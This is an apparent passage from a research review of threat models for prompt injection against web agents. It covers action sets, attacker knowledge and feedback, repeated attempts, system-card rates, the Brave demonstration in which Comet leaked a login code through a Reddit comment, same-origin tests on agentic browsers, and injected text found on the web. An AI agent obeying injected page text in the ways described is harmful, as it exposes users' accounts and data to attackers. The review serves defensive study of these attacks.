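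Developers publish most of the information about which actions their agents can take. It is of limited use to an attacker because agents don't all have the same four actions, and an attacker who knows that an agent can click still doesn't know what a click will do on a particular page.

### How far do action sets agree?

The agent that Zou and colleagues tested has 12 actions, almost the same ones as in the original WebArena. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes software that runs agents on six benchmarks, including WebArena, through one interface. *SkillAny* (2026), a method for teaching agents new skills while they work, uses a BrowserGym-style set of 15 actions. The agent in *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) browses live websites such as Amazon with seven actions. OpenAI's developer guide lists nine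 actions for its commercial computer tool, which can operate a browser or a whole desktop.

| Operation | WebArena style | BrowserGym style | WebVoyager | OpenAI's computer tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | click | click | click | click, double_click |
| Enter text | type | fill | input | type |
| Scroll | scroll | scroll | scroll | scroll |
| Open a given address | goto | goto | none, but can jump to a search engine | none |
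| Go back or forward | go_back, go_forward | go_back, go_forward | back | none |
| Open, switch and close tabs | three actions | three actions | none | none |
| Use other keys or mouse movements | press, hover | keyboard_press, hover | none | keypress, move, drag |
| Choose from a menu | none | select_option | none | none |
| Wait | none | noop | wait | wait |
| Take a screenshot | none | none | none | screenshot |
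| Reply or finish | stop | send_msg_to_user, report_infeasible | answer | none |

All four sets let the agent click, enter text and scroll, although the actions' names vary. Only two include goto. WebVoyager can jump to a search engine and start again when it gets stuck. An agent using OpenAI's tool could type an address into the browser's address bar, but only if the harness gives it the whole browser window, not just the page.

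Other research agents differ more. *AgentOccam* (2024) starts from WebArena's actions and removes scroll, goto and all tab actions, aiming to drop actions that are non-essential or require a sense of physical interaction. The agent that Villa and Tan used has no scroll action, and it has goto only in their WASP tests. So of the four common actions, all of these agents share only clicking and entering text.

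An action can also be on the list but unavailable at a given moment. In *WebOperator* (2025), the agent can scroll only when the page is too long to fit, and can switch tabs only when more than one is open. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark with an adaptive attacker, includes goto but restricts it to the website where the user's task takes place. That limit would not have blocked the addresses in Zou and colleagues' experiment, because those addresses were on the same site as the second task.

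Zou and colleagues' list therefore describes their own harness accurately, but web agents in general less accurately. All their models ran in a harness with goto, so the attack success rates are weak evidence about agents that have no such action.

### Why outsiders can learn the actions

Academic researchers publish action sets so that others can repeat their experiments and compare agents fairly. An agent with an extra action might do better on a benchmark for that reason alone. The *SkillAny* experiments therefore use the same actions for the new method and its baselines, and the paper lists them all. Zhou and colleagues released WebArena's code, and Zou and colleagues printed their agent's entire system prompt, including a description of each action.

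People can also download records of agents at work. *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) used BrowserGym to collect 26,749 attempts at tasks on the WebArena sites, and released them all. It trained a small model on the 39,339 steps from successful attempts. Each step contains the agent's reasoning and the action it chose, written as a short function call.

Companies that sell access to their models have a different reason to publish. Their customers often write the harness, and to do so they need to know every action the model can request. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a documentation page, describes 17 tools with names such as "left_click", "type" and "zoom", and states that the developer's application runs every call. Anthropic couldn't give these names to every developer who needs them and still keep them secret from the public.

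It is harder for an outsider to tell which actions a finished product uses. OpenAI's guide lets developers replace the standard actions with their own functions, which might pick out a button by its text instead of its position. It also describes a setup in which the model writes whole scripts, with loops and direct access to the page's structure. A shopper's agent could use either arrangement without anyone outside the company knowing. An attacker who knows the common actions therefore knows a good deal about agents in general, but may not know exactly how the one that opens the kettle listing works.

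### What the names leave out

To click something, the agent has to give the number the harness assigned to it or its position on the screen. The kettle seller may know that the action is called "click", but doesn't know which number or position the "Add to Cart" button will have when a particular shopper's agent opens the page.

Not knowing the agent's action set or element numbers doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. Shoppers usually don't know them either. They ask for a kettle in ordinary language, and the model works out which action to use and on which element. If the model accepts an attacker's request as though it came from the user, it can do the same for the attacker.

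Goto is different because it takes an address, which means the same thing on every page. An attacker who can assume the agent has goto needs to know less about which page the agent will be on when it acts. This may be one reason goto matters so much in an experiment about crossing from one website to another.

The larger gap in the attacker's knowledge is what an action does. Villa and Tan point out that the same click might complete a purchase, reply to a review or open an advertisement, depending on the element. They contrast this with agents that use purpose-built tools, such as a function for sending email that takes a recipient, a subject and a body. That function's name describes its effect, whereas the site determines what a click does.

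The kettle seller therefore can't tell from a list of actions what harm an agent could do on the marketplace. The seller has to learn that from the marketplace itself, which is usually easy, since anyone with an account can see the page for changing the delivery address and the button for messaging other users. Reading about harnesses or marketplaces would not reveal the user's actual task, which Zou and colleagues withhold from the attacker.

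### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information that the sender and receiver can easily change if it leaks, needs to stay secret. The cipher's design is a poor thing to keep secret because many people share it and replacing it is slow and expensive.

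The names of an agent's actions are part of its design. They are the same for every user of a harness, and a developer who changes them has to update the prompt and the software that depends on them. Suppose a company's claim that its shopping agent resists injected text holds only for attackers who don't know that the text-entry action is called "fill". The agent's security would then depend on a word that appears in published papers. Testers who assumed the attacker didn't know this word would report a low attack success rate and miss the problem.

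There is little reason to expect that choosing random action names for each session would stop an attack. The harness would give the model the new names, and an attacker could not look them up, but the model could still follow a plain-language request to press a button. At most, random names might stop attack texts that copy the harness's own format.

Kerckhoffs's principle supports assuming that the attacker knows anything in the shared design. It gives no reason to assume that the attacker knows facts about one user or one visit, such as what the shopper asked for or which number a button received. These facts are closer to secret keys, although some may be easy to guess.

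Applied strictly, the principle would give the attacker more than Zou and colleagues' list does, including the exact action set, any limits on it, the harness's code and the wording of the system prompt. Evtimov and colleagues object that such full knowledge is unrealistic. Their objection is fair when estimating the risk from ordinary attackers, but it is much weaker for the names of common actions, which an attacker can learn in a few minutes. Assuming the attacker knows these names hardly distorts an estimate of average risk, and assuming otherwise could make a defence look better than it is.

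### How much is this knowledge worth?

Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the common actions and did not vary this assumption. To measure how much this knowledge helps the attacker, researchers would need to make the same request with and without the harness's names for actions, on the same pages and with the same models. They would also need to test wrong names, since an attacker without this knowledge might guess incorrectly.

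A 2024 experiment suggests that guessing wrong could hurt an attacker more than not knowing. Debenedetti and colleagues, who built AgentDojo, varied whether their attacker knew the names of the user and the model. Compared with using no names, correct names made the attack only slightly more successful, but incorrect ones made it considerably less so. The models tested are now old, and the result may not apply to the names of actions. A text that addresses the wrong person is obviously out of place, whereas one that says "type" where the harness uses "fill" is still easy to understand.

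The harness can also reduce the effect of a wrong action name. When BrowserGym can't interpret an action, it includes the error message in the agent's next observation. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues designed this to help agents recover from their own mistakes, but a model that copied a nonexistent action from an injected text would get the same chance to find the right one, or to notice that something was wrong.

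WASP also varied the attacker's knowledge, comparing attackers who knew the user's task with attackers who didn't. Neither that experiment nor the one on AgentDojo isolates the effect of knowing the names of the agent's actions.

Villa and Tan's results provide indirect evidence about the goto action. They tested three kinds of deceptive pop-up on WebArena, using an agent without goto. Without their defence, the attacks succeeded in 63.9%, 92.5% and 100% of cases, so an attacker evidently doesn't need the agent to have goto if a click is enough. But these figures can't be used to compare clicking with goto. Villa and Tan counted an attack as successful when the agent interacted with the malicious content, for example by clicking a link, which is a much easier goal than changing the user's email address. The pop-ups also appeared in front of the agent during its task, while Zou and colleagues'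 text had to work from an old record.

### What a short list gives the defender

A fixed list of actions also helps the agent's defenders. Every action passes through the harness before it reaches the browser, so the harness can inspect each one and block it. If the list is short and complete, the developer can write a rule for every entry.

In one exercise in OpenAI's sample code, the agent may only take screenshots and make an ordinary left click on a single element that opens some pickup details. The code refuses the seven other actions and any click outside that element's borders. It rechecks the position immediately before clicking, because the page may have moved since the first check. Even if injected text persuaded the model to request something else, the harness would still allow only screenshots and that click.

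Checks like this have to cover every way of reaching the same result. In an example from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, an agent can press a forum's upvote button by giving its identifier, by selecting it and pressing Enter, or by clicking at its position on the screen. A harness that blocked only the first would leave the other two open. Anthropic's tool raises a related problem because the model can return several actions at once, and one batch can complete a process with several steps. Anthropic therefore advises developers who ask a person to confirm important actions to do so before each action runs.

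An agent that writes its own code is not limited to a short list of actions. BrowserGym's most basic action is a piece of Python code, which can do anything the surrounding system permits. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues acknowledge that running arbitrary, untrusted code puts users at risk, and they provide a way to limit the agent to a chosen list of actions, which BrowserGym uses by default. The scripts in OpenAI's guide raise the same concern, and there the developer is responsible for isolating the code and restricting its network access. For such agents, a threat model that assumes the attacker knows about goto, click, type and scroll greatly understates what a successful attacker could get the agent to do.

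Even with a complete list, the harness has to judge what each action means. Goto is fairly easy to judge because the request includes the address, which the harness can compare with a list of permitted sites. A click is harder. OpenAI's sample works because its developer knew the page, the task and the one element the agent needed. A general shopping agent visits pages its developers have never seen, so its harness has to find out whether clicking element 1582 buys a kettle or deletes an account. Villa and Tan's defence tries to infer this from the element's place on the page, then blocks actions the user's task doesn't require.

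### When the site names the actions

WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, would let websites supply some of this missing meaning. A site could declare functions for agents to call, each with a name, a description and a list of accepted inputs. The marketplace might declare one function that searches for products and another that adds a product to the cart. An agent could then call the second function directly instead of finding and clicking the right button.

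This would make the harness's job easier in one respect, because a request to add two kettles to the cart is much easier to judge than a click on element 1582. Web agents would be more like the email example, where the function's name and inputs show what it is supposed to do. The harness could let the agent search freely but ask the shopper before the agent buys anything.

If each site offered its own functions to agents, agents would no longer share one short set of actions that is much the same everywhere. But the functions would have to be visible to visiting agents, so an attacker could normally look them up by visiting the site. By Kerckhoffs's reasoning, a threat model for such agents should assume that the attacker knows the functions on any site they can use. Knowing these functions would tell the attacker more than knowing about "click", because their names reveal what the site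 lets an agent do.

The declarations create a new risk because WebMCP lets the website write part of the agent's list of actions. For ordinary clicks, the people who build the harness write that list and describe each action to the model. Montti (2026), in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, reports that Chrome, in its guidance on the standard, warns that attackers can manipulate agents through the tools those agents are built to trust. For example, a dishonest site might describe a function as a price check when it places an order. Because the name looks harmless, the harness could approve a call that it would have refused under an honest name.

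The kettle seller, who controls only a listing, could not declare a function, but a company whose script runs in the marketplace's own page might be able to. The seller's words could still reach the model if the marketplace itself declares a function that returns product details, because the output will include whatever the seller wrote in the description.

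## How much else does the attacker know, and how many attempts are allowed?

An attacker can very easily learn which actions an agent can take. Other information is harder to get and could be more useful, such as the model's parameters, the user's request and the results of earlier attacks. The number of attempts the attacker gets also matters. Zou and colleagues' list doesn't include feedback or the number of attempts. Their main experiment in effect allowed one attempt with each kind of text for each pair of tasks.

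What the attacker knows doesn't depend on where the attacker can write. *WAInjectBench* (2025) lists two attacks that assume a hostile website owner: WebInject, which needs the model's parameters, and EIA, which doesn't. It also lists an attack in which an ordinary user posts an altered picture, with one version for attackers who have the parameters and another for those who don't.

### Access to the model's parameters

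*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), also titled *WebInject*, describes an attacker who tries to mislead agents that work from screenshots by changing a page's colours too slightly for people to notice. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, and prepares for ten likely requests that a language model wrote for each page. An attack succeeds only if the agent chooses exactly the action the attacker wanted, such as a click at one position. Attacks succeeded 96.3% to 97.5% of the time on five open models of up to 11 billion parameters. Written instructions in a pop-up succeeded at most 34.5% of the time on the same models.

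The exact wording of the user's request mattered little. On one set of pages, one model chose the attacker's action 98.8% of the time when the user made a request the attacker had prepared for, and 95.7% of the time when the user reworded it. In both cases, though, the attacker had foreseen what the user wanted.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can also revise the page thousands of times against a private copy, and the victim's agent opens only the finished version. Limiting this attacker to one attempt on the victim would therefore make little difference.

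*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also gives the attacker the model's parameters, but lets them control only one picture on the page, about 300 pixels square. The attacker is a merchant or advertiser on an honest site, and the kettle seller already has that much control. On 163 tasks from Mind2Web, the picture led the model to propose the attacker's chosen action in 95.0% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model and the agent. SeeAct, one of the two agents, then has to match the proposal to an element on the page, and the attack still worked after that step in 70.2% to 97.2% of cases.

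Dai and colleagues also rebuilt WebInject, because its code wasn't available, and let it alter the whole page, as the original could. With the same powers, their version worked 34.4% of the time on a Llama model for which Xilong Wang and colleagues report 97.2%. The two studies used different pages and different definitions of success, and the rebuilt attack may also be weaker.

Neither study tested closed models such as Claude or GPT. Xilong Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test whether their altered pages would work on such models, and Dai and colleagues list as a limitation that their attack needs the model's parameters. The kettle seller could download an open model and prepare a picture for it, but would still have to guess which model a shopper's agent runs on. The rates above 95% are therefore weak evidence about the danger to shoppers in general.

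### Knowledge of the user's request

Dai and colleagues' experiment also gave the attacker information that a real merchant wouldn't have. A language model chose each target action based on the user's request as well as the page, but a merchant normally uploads a picture before the shopper makes a request.

In WASP, attackers who knew the user's request could divert agents more easily, and this knowledge can also help an attacker choose a better goal. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies near-target injections, which aim for a result that resembles a correct answer but contains an error or something harmful. In its example, a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. A near-target attack would have the assistant write the announcement with the wrong time, whereas a cruder attack would make it abandon the task.

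The software that generated the attacks received the user's request, the relevant documents and a correct answer to start from, but had no access to the model's internals. The researchers fixed the attacks in advance and used the same ones on all seven models, with up to three tries for each task. They counted a task as a success for the attacker if any try worked.

Near-target attacks succeeded more often than attacks with a fixed goal on every model. On language tasks such as answering questions, their success rate was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher when the goal was an incorrect answer and 1.7 to 17.3 points higher when it was a harmful one. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, succeeded 3.2% of the time with fixed goals and 36.7% of the time when the goal was an incorrect answer, so the fixed-goal rate alone would have been misleading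 about how well that training worked.

Gong and colleagues tested language tasks and agents with purpose-built tools, not agents in a browser. Part of the increase may come from the detailed information used to design the near-target attacks rather than from the choice of goal.

An obvious near-target goal for the kettle seller is to make the agent buy the wrong kettle. The seller can't see the shopper's request but could often guess roughly what it is, because most people who open a kettle listing want a kettle. The seller would be less likely to guess the $40 limit or the demand for good reviews.

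### Feedback from earlier attempts

How much an adaptive attacker can learn from failed attempts depends on what it gets to see. In *ANGLER*, the attacker learns after each run whether the user's task succeeded, whether the attack succeeded and how far the attack got, but it never sees the model's parameters or private reasoning. *ANGLER* compares this attacker with one that doesn't adapt, on the same tasks across nine simulated websites. Across eight agents, the average attack success rate was 20.36% with adaptation and 15.24% without. Both attackers had the same number of runs, so the increase of about a third came from using them better.

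This attacker is stronger than the kettle seller in some ways and weaker in others. One of the five types of attack adds text to the user's own instruction, which nobody can do by editing a listing. The attacker also gets a report after each run from a program that checks the website's internal state. The seller would see an order arrive, but probably wouldn't know that an agent had opened the right page and then done something else. But the researchers made the attacker spread its runs across the tasks, while a real attacker could concentrate on the easiest ones.

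In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Rose and colleagues allow the attacker much richer feedback during preparation. MUZZLE is an automated red-teaming system, meaning software that searches for attacks to test an agent's security. The attacker runs a copy of the agent on the user's task and watches the messages between the agent and its model. When an attack fails, the system analyzes the record and tries again. Once it finds an attack that works, the attacker needs only an ordinary user's access to post the text.

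Syros and colleagues call their attacker black-box because it has no privileged access to the agent's code or settings. But the messages it intercepts would normally include the system prompt, and MUZZLE also uses the agent's written reasoning. The attacker in *ANGLER* sees neither the model's internals nor its reasoning. Studies that deny the attacker access to the model's parameters can therefore differ a great deal in what else they let the attacker see.

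MUZZLE found 44 attacks on four web applications, including three that crossed from one application to another. This is a count of discoveries, so it can't be compared with a success rate. It shows that working attacks exist and that software can find them, but not how often they would succeed if the attacker hadn't tested them on the user's task beforehand.

An attacker can also get feedback during the attack. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small web agent inside a "world model", an AI model that predicts the next page after each action. The attacker is a page author who wants to stop the agent from completing its task. At each step, the attacker sees the current page and the agent's chosen action, then decides whether to inject or wait. The attacker can make at most eleven of these decisions in a run and can inject only once.

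The world model also limits what the attacker can change. It adds an ordinary notice in the style of the page, but softens or drops an implausible request, such as one to remove the whole site. Hashmi and colleagues wanted to keep attacks within what a real page author could produce. Their attacker's timing is harder to justify for the kettle seller, who has to write the description before the agent arrives and can't change it between clicks. A hostile site owner could come closer to that timing, since a script can react to what a visitor does.

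Hashmi and colleagues measure how often the agent completes the user's task, not how often the attacker achieves a particular goal. Against Kimi-K3, a large model not used in training, training raised the agent's completion rate from 23.00% to 30.72%. The remaining 69.28% is not an attack success rate, because the trained agent also failed 18.67% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and the world model can accidentally remove a button that the task requires. Training also raised the completion rate without attacks, from 74.89% to 81.33%, so part of the improvement under attack probably comes from greater skill at the tasks.

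The table puts each study's result beside its assumptions, with Zou and colleagues' study for comparison.

| Study | Access to the model | Knowledge of the user's task | Feedback | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Cannot alter the weights or system prompts | Common types of task | None | One for each pair of tasks and kind of text | 13.5% success for GPT-OSS-120B in full runs |
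| Xilong Wang and colleagues | White-box | Ten guessed requests for each page | Private practice on the model | One finished page | 96.3% to 97.5% success |
| Dai and colleagues | White-box | Request used to choose the attacker's goal | Private practice on the model | One finished picture | 95.0% to 98.5% success, or 70.2% to 97.2% after SeeAct's second stage |
| *ANGLER* | No internals or private reasoning | Known | Outcome and progress after each run | A fixed number of runs | 20.36% success, against 15.24% without adapting |
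| Syros and colleagues | No parameters, but sees the model's inputs and outputs while preparing | Known while preparing | Full records of failed runs | Repeated tries while preparing | 44 attacks found |
| Hashmi and colleagues | Cannot alter the parameters or instructions | Sees each page and action | Live, during the run | One injection, up to eleven decisions | Task completion of 30.72%, up from 23.00% |
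| Gong and colleagues | Black-box | Request, documents and a correct answer | None | Three for each task | 9.3 to 35.8 points above fixed goals, for incorrect answers |

The two white-box studies have the highest success rates, but this doesn't measure how much knowing the model's parameters helps an attacker, because those studies also used small models and counted an attack as successful after a single wrong action. *ANGLER* counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's change to the website was still in place when the run ended.

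### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has this chance of succeeding at least once:

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

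If an agent resists 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who reported only the 1% success rate per attempt would make the agent sound much safer than it is against someone who can keep trying.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are easier than others. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 1% across 100 tasks. If every task is equally vulnerable, 100 independent attempts at each will succeed at least once on about 63 of them. But the average is also 1% if the attack always succeeds on one task and never on the other 99, in which case extra attempts don't help the attacker.

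Attempts can also affect each other. An attacker who learns from failures may do better on the fiftieth try than on the first, which would make the total higher than the formula gives. But if the attacker keeps submitting slight variations of one text, they may all fail for the same reason. The marketplace might also notice a seller's strange descriptions and close the account long before the hundredth attempt.

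Gray Swan, a security company, measured the effect on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The table compares the success rates in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* with the rates the formula gives for independent attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
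| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, most likely because some test cases were much harder than others and the attacker succeeded on the easy ones early. The last measured figure matches only by coincidence the 63% in the earlier example, where each attempt succeeded just 1% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern when it operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to exceed 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so the number of attempts is hard to interpret without a description of the setting.

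The kettle seller, by contrast, uses a single text against many people. If 1,000 shoppers' agents open the listing, the seller gets 1,000 attempts, each against a different shopper. At a 1% success rate, ten of those shoppers would be victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Each shopper faces a risk of only 1%, but the seller may still make a profit. A test that allows 100 attempts on one target instead measures how long that target can resist an attacker who keeps changing the attack.

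### What developers report about browser agents

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards, and Anthropic's now regularly cover prompt injection. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 against it, and the system card for their successors has a section on it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review, covers that section.

Anthropic described a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The company gave results for the model alone and with each of two versions of the safeguards around it.

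| Model | Model only | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4, the oldest of the four, had a lower rate with the safeguards than Opus 4.5 had without them. Someone who compared one company's model alone with another company's protected product could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

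Anthropic calculated the 1.4% as a share of all the attacks each model encountered, so it doesn't show how many environments had at least one successful attack. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 1.4% would mean at least one success in about 76% of environments. If the successes were concentrated in a few environments, the share would be much lower.

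Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved agent safety most in resistance to prompt injection, including in browsers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate was 0% across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

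Unlike the 1.4%, the zero stays the same whether researchers count attacks or scenarios. But 129 scenarios can't rule out a small risk. A model that failed in 2.3% of similar scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 129. The result also applies only to the attackers in the test, and Gray Swan's attackers sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

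A test that a model always passes can't show further progress either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it simply as "more resistant". Opus 5.5 could at best tie with Opus 5 on a browser test where Opus 5 had already reached 0%.

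Better resistance to injected text also doesn't protect against a malicious user. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model tested. Zou and colleagues' threat model excludes users who deliberately ask for harm, so a model could improve by their measure while refusing those users less often.

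The next table shows which of these rates can be compared.

| Rates | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in the browser test: 8.0% alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards | Yes | The model, attacker and method of counting are the same |
| Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts: 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.0% for Opus 5 | Yes | Both models faced the same test with the same number of attempts |
| Browser tests: 1.4% for Opus 4.5, 0% for Opus 5 | Only roughly | The test may have changed between the two models |
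| Opus 4.5: 1.4% in the browser test, 63% in Gray Swan's | No | One is a share of attacks, while the other allows 100 attempts for one success |
| 97.5% for WebInject, 0% for Opus 5 | No | WebInject's attacker had the parameters of a small open model |

Tests change from one card to the next. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic assessed resistance to prompt injection partly with a new benchmark. Replacing a test that has become too easy is sensible, but it makes long-term trends harder to follow. Developers can avoid this by running the new test on the old model too.

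## Do attacks on deployed agents and live websites fit these assumptions?

Zou and colleagues, like most researchers who study web agents, used copies of websites and planted the injected text themselves. Researchers have also come closer to ordinary use by attacking commercial agents to show what is possible, and by searching live websites for text that other people wrote for AI systems to read. The attacks on commercial agents don't show that criminals use the same methods, and finding injected text on a live website doesn't show that any agent has obeyed it. Iqbal doesn't separate the two kinds of evidence, and cites both as signs that such attacks are "already manifesting in practice".

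### A Reddit comment and Perplexity's Comet

In July 2025, Brave, a browser company that is developing its own agent, found a vulnerability in Perplexity's Comet. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a demonstration in which a user opened a Reddit post and clicked a button to summarize it. One comment contained injected text behind a spoiler tag, which hides words until the reader clicks them. Comet gave the model part of the page without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the instructions in the comment. The agent looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then have taken over the Perplexity account.

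This attacker needed only an ordinary Reddit account, so the demonstration supports the assumption that an attacker needs only to write user content. Chaikin and Sahib mention no condition in the text, and the agent acted during the same task. The attacker had to know that Comet could open addresses, read pages and type, which is close to what Zou and colleagues assume. The attack also relied on how Perplexity's login works and on the user being logged in to Gmail. An outsider can learn how the login works by opening an account, and Gmail is popular enough that an attacker can reasonably guess the user has it.

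In Brave's demonstration, Comet completed an attacker's goal that took several steps on three websites. The agents in WASP usually failed at easier goals than this, so by the summer of 2025 an agent's incompetence was no longer much protection. But Brave didn't publish a success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would have worked.

Perplexity made a first fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. The vulnerability appeared to be fixed by August 13, and Brave published the details a week later. Chaikin and Sahib then added that further testing showed Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack. They had reported it again, and they don't mention a final fix.

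A comment on social media also redirected another company's agent, ChatGPT Atlas, in research presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 and described in PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*. The researchers had begun reporting the individual problems to companies in late 2025, so the demonstrations may not reflect the newest versions.

Outsiders can't always check whether a company has fixed a problem. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports working attacks, including data theft, but doesn't name the products because the companies declined to coordinate the disclosure.

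### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Brave's demonstration moved data from Gmail to Reddit. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on Reddit from doing this. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested whether seven agentic browsers keep websites isolated from each other. They ran the experiments on their own test websites in January and February 2026. The table shows some of the results. ChatGPT Atlas appears twice because it behaved differently in Agent Mode.

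| Browser agent | Read a frame from another site | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked | Ran its own code in the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
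| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

In four of the seven browsers, the agent could read another site's frame and type text, the two abilities an attacker needs to move data between sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode, where injected text led the agent to copy data from one site into a form that sent it to another. In one version, the data went from an embedded frame to the outer page, and in the other, it went from the outer page to the frame. The second version is probably more dangerous, because third-party frames rarely contain secrets, while an advertiser's frame could appear on a page that shows the user's email.

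The other three agents refused to follow the page's instructions, even though the user had told them to. The researchers tried only simple text and warn that something more sophisticated might succeed. Their results show that these three agents had dangerous access, but not that anyone could have exploited it at the time.

The attacker in this study controlled the whole page or a frame in it and could add a form that submits itself, but still needed the agent to read the other site. A commenter or the kettle seller could not control the page or a frame, or add such a form.

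In the paper's main example, the injected text applies when the user asks for a summary, which is a condition on the user's request by Chang and colleagues' definition. But the user does ask for a summary, so the example provides no evidence that an agent would wait for that request before following the injected text.

The table also suggests that knowing the common actions helps an attacker less against commercial products than against research agents. Three of the seven agents couldn't or wouldn't type at all, so an attacker who assumed that every agent can click and type would be wrong about them. Claude for Chrome, on the other hand, could run code. However, anyone can find out what a product does by trying it.

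Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to all the companies more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded thoughtfully, but OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The University of Washington later said that Perplexity had also declined the report and that Anthropic and Firefox hadn't responded. It also said there was no clear way to solve the problems while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Neither the researchers nor the university reports that any company has fixed the problems.

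### Who puts injected text on live websites?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* measured how common injected text is on the public web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they confirmed 12,075 pieces of injected text on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million.

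| Who placed the text | Pieces of injected text | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| The owner of a listing or posting, such as a seller or an employer | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| An ordinary user, for example in a comment | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who writes product descriptions and forum posts, so the closest match is sellers, employers and ordinary users. They placed 19.4% of the injected text. Counting by host raises their share to 37%, because one site operator can repeat the same text on thousands of pages. People who don't control a site therefore already write text for AI systems, though site operators write most of it.

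Much of this text would never reach a web agent. More than half of what operators placed was in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Searches of two other services brought the total to 15,387 examples. About 70% of these were in places that browsers never show, such as headers and comments in the page's code, so an agent that works from screenshots or an accessibility tree wouldn't see them. They are usually aimed at crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk.

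The count is also a lower bound. Common Crawl contains little from social media or from pages that require a login, so the search would probably miss much of the user content that most resembles the comment in Brave's demonstration. It could also miss unusual wording, other languages, text inside pictures, and pages that a site shows only to agents.

Three security teams published findings in 2026. Google also searched Common Crawl and checked the matches with an AI model and then by hand. Palo Alto Networks used data from its own security products. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, one that used fake software documentation and another that used a fake cryptocurrency site.

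| Report | Pages examined | Injected text found | Who placed it | Agents known to have obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 1.2 billion URLs | 12,075 pieces on 9,676 pages | Mostly site operators | None reported |
| Google | 2 to 3 billion in each monthly snapshot | No count given | Mostly individual site authors | None reported |
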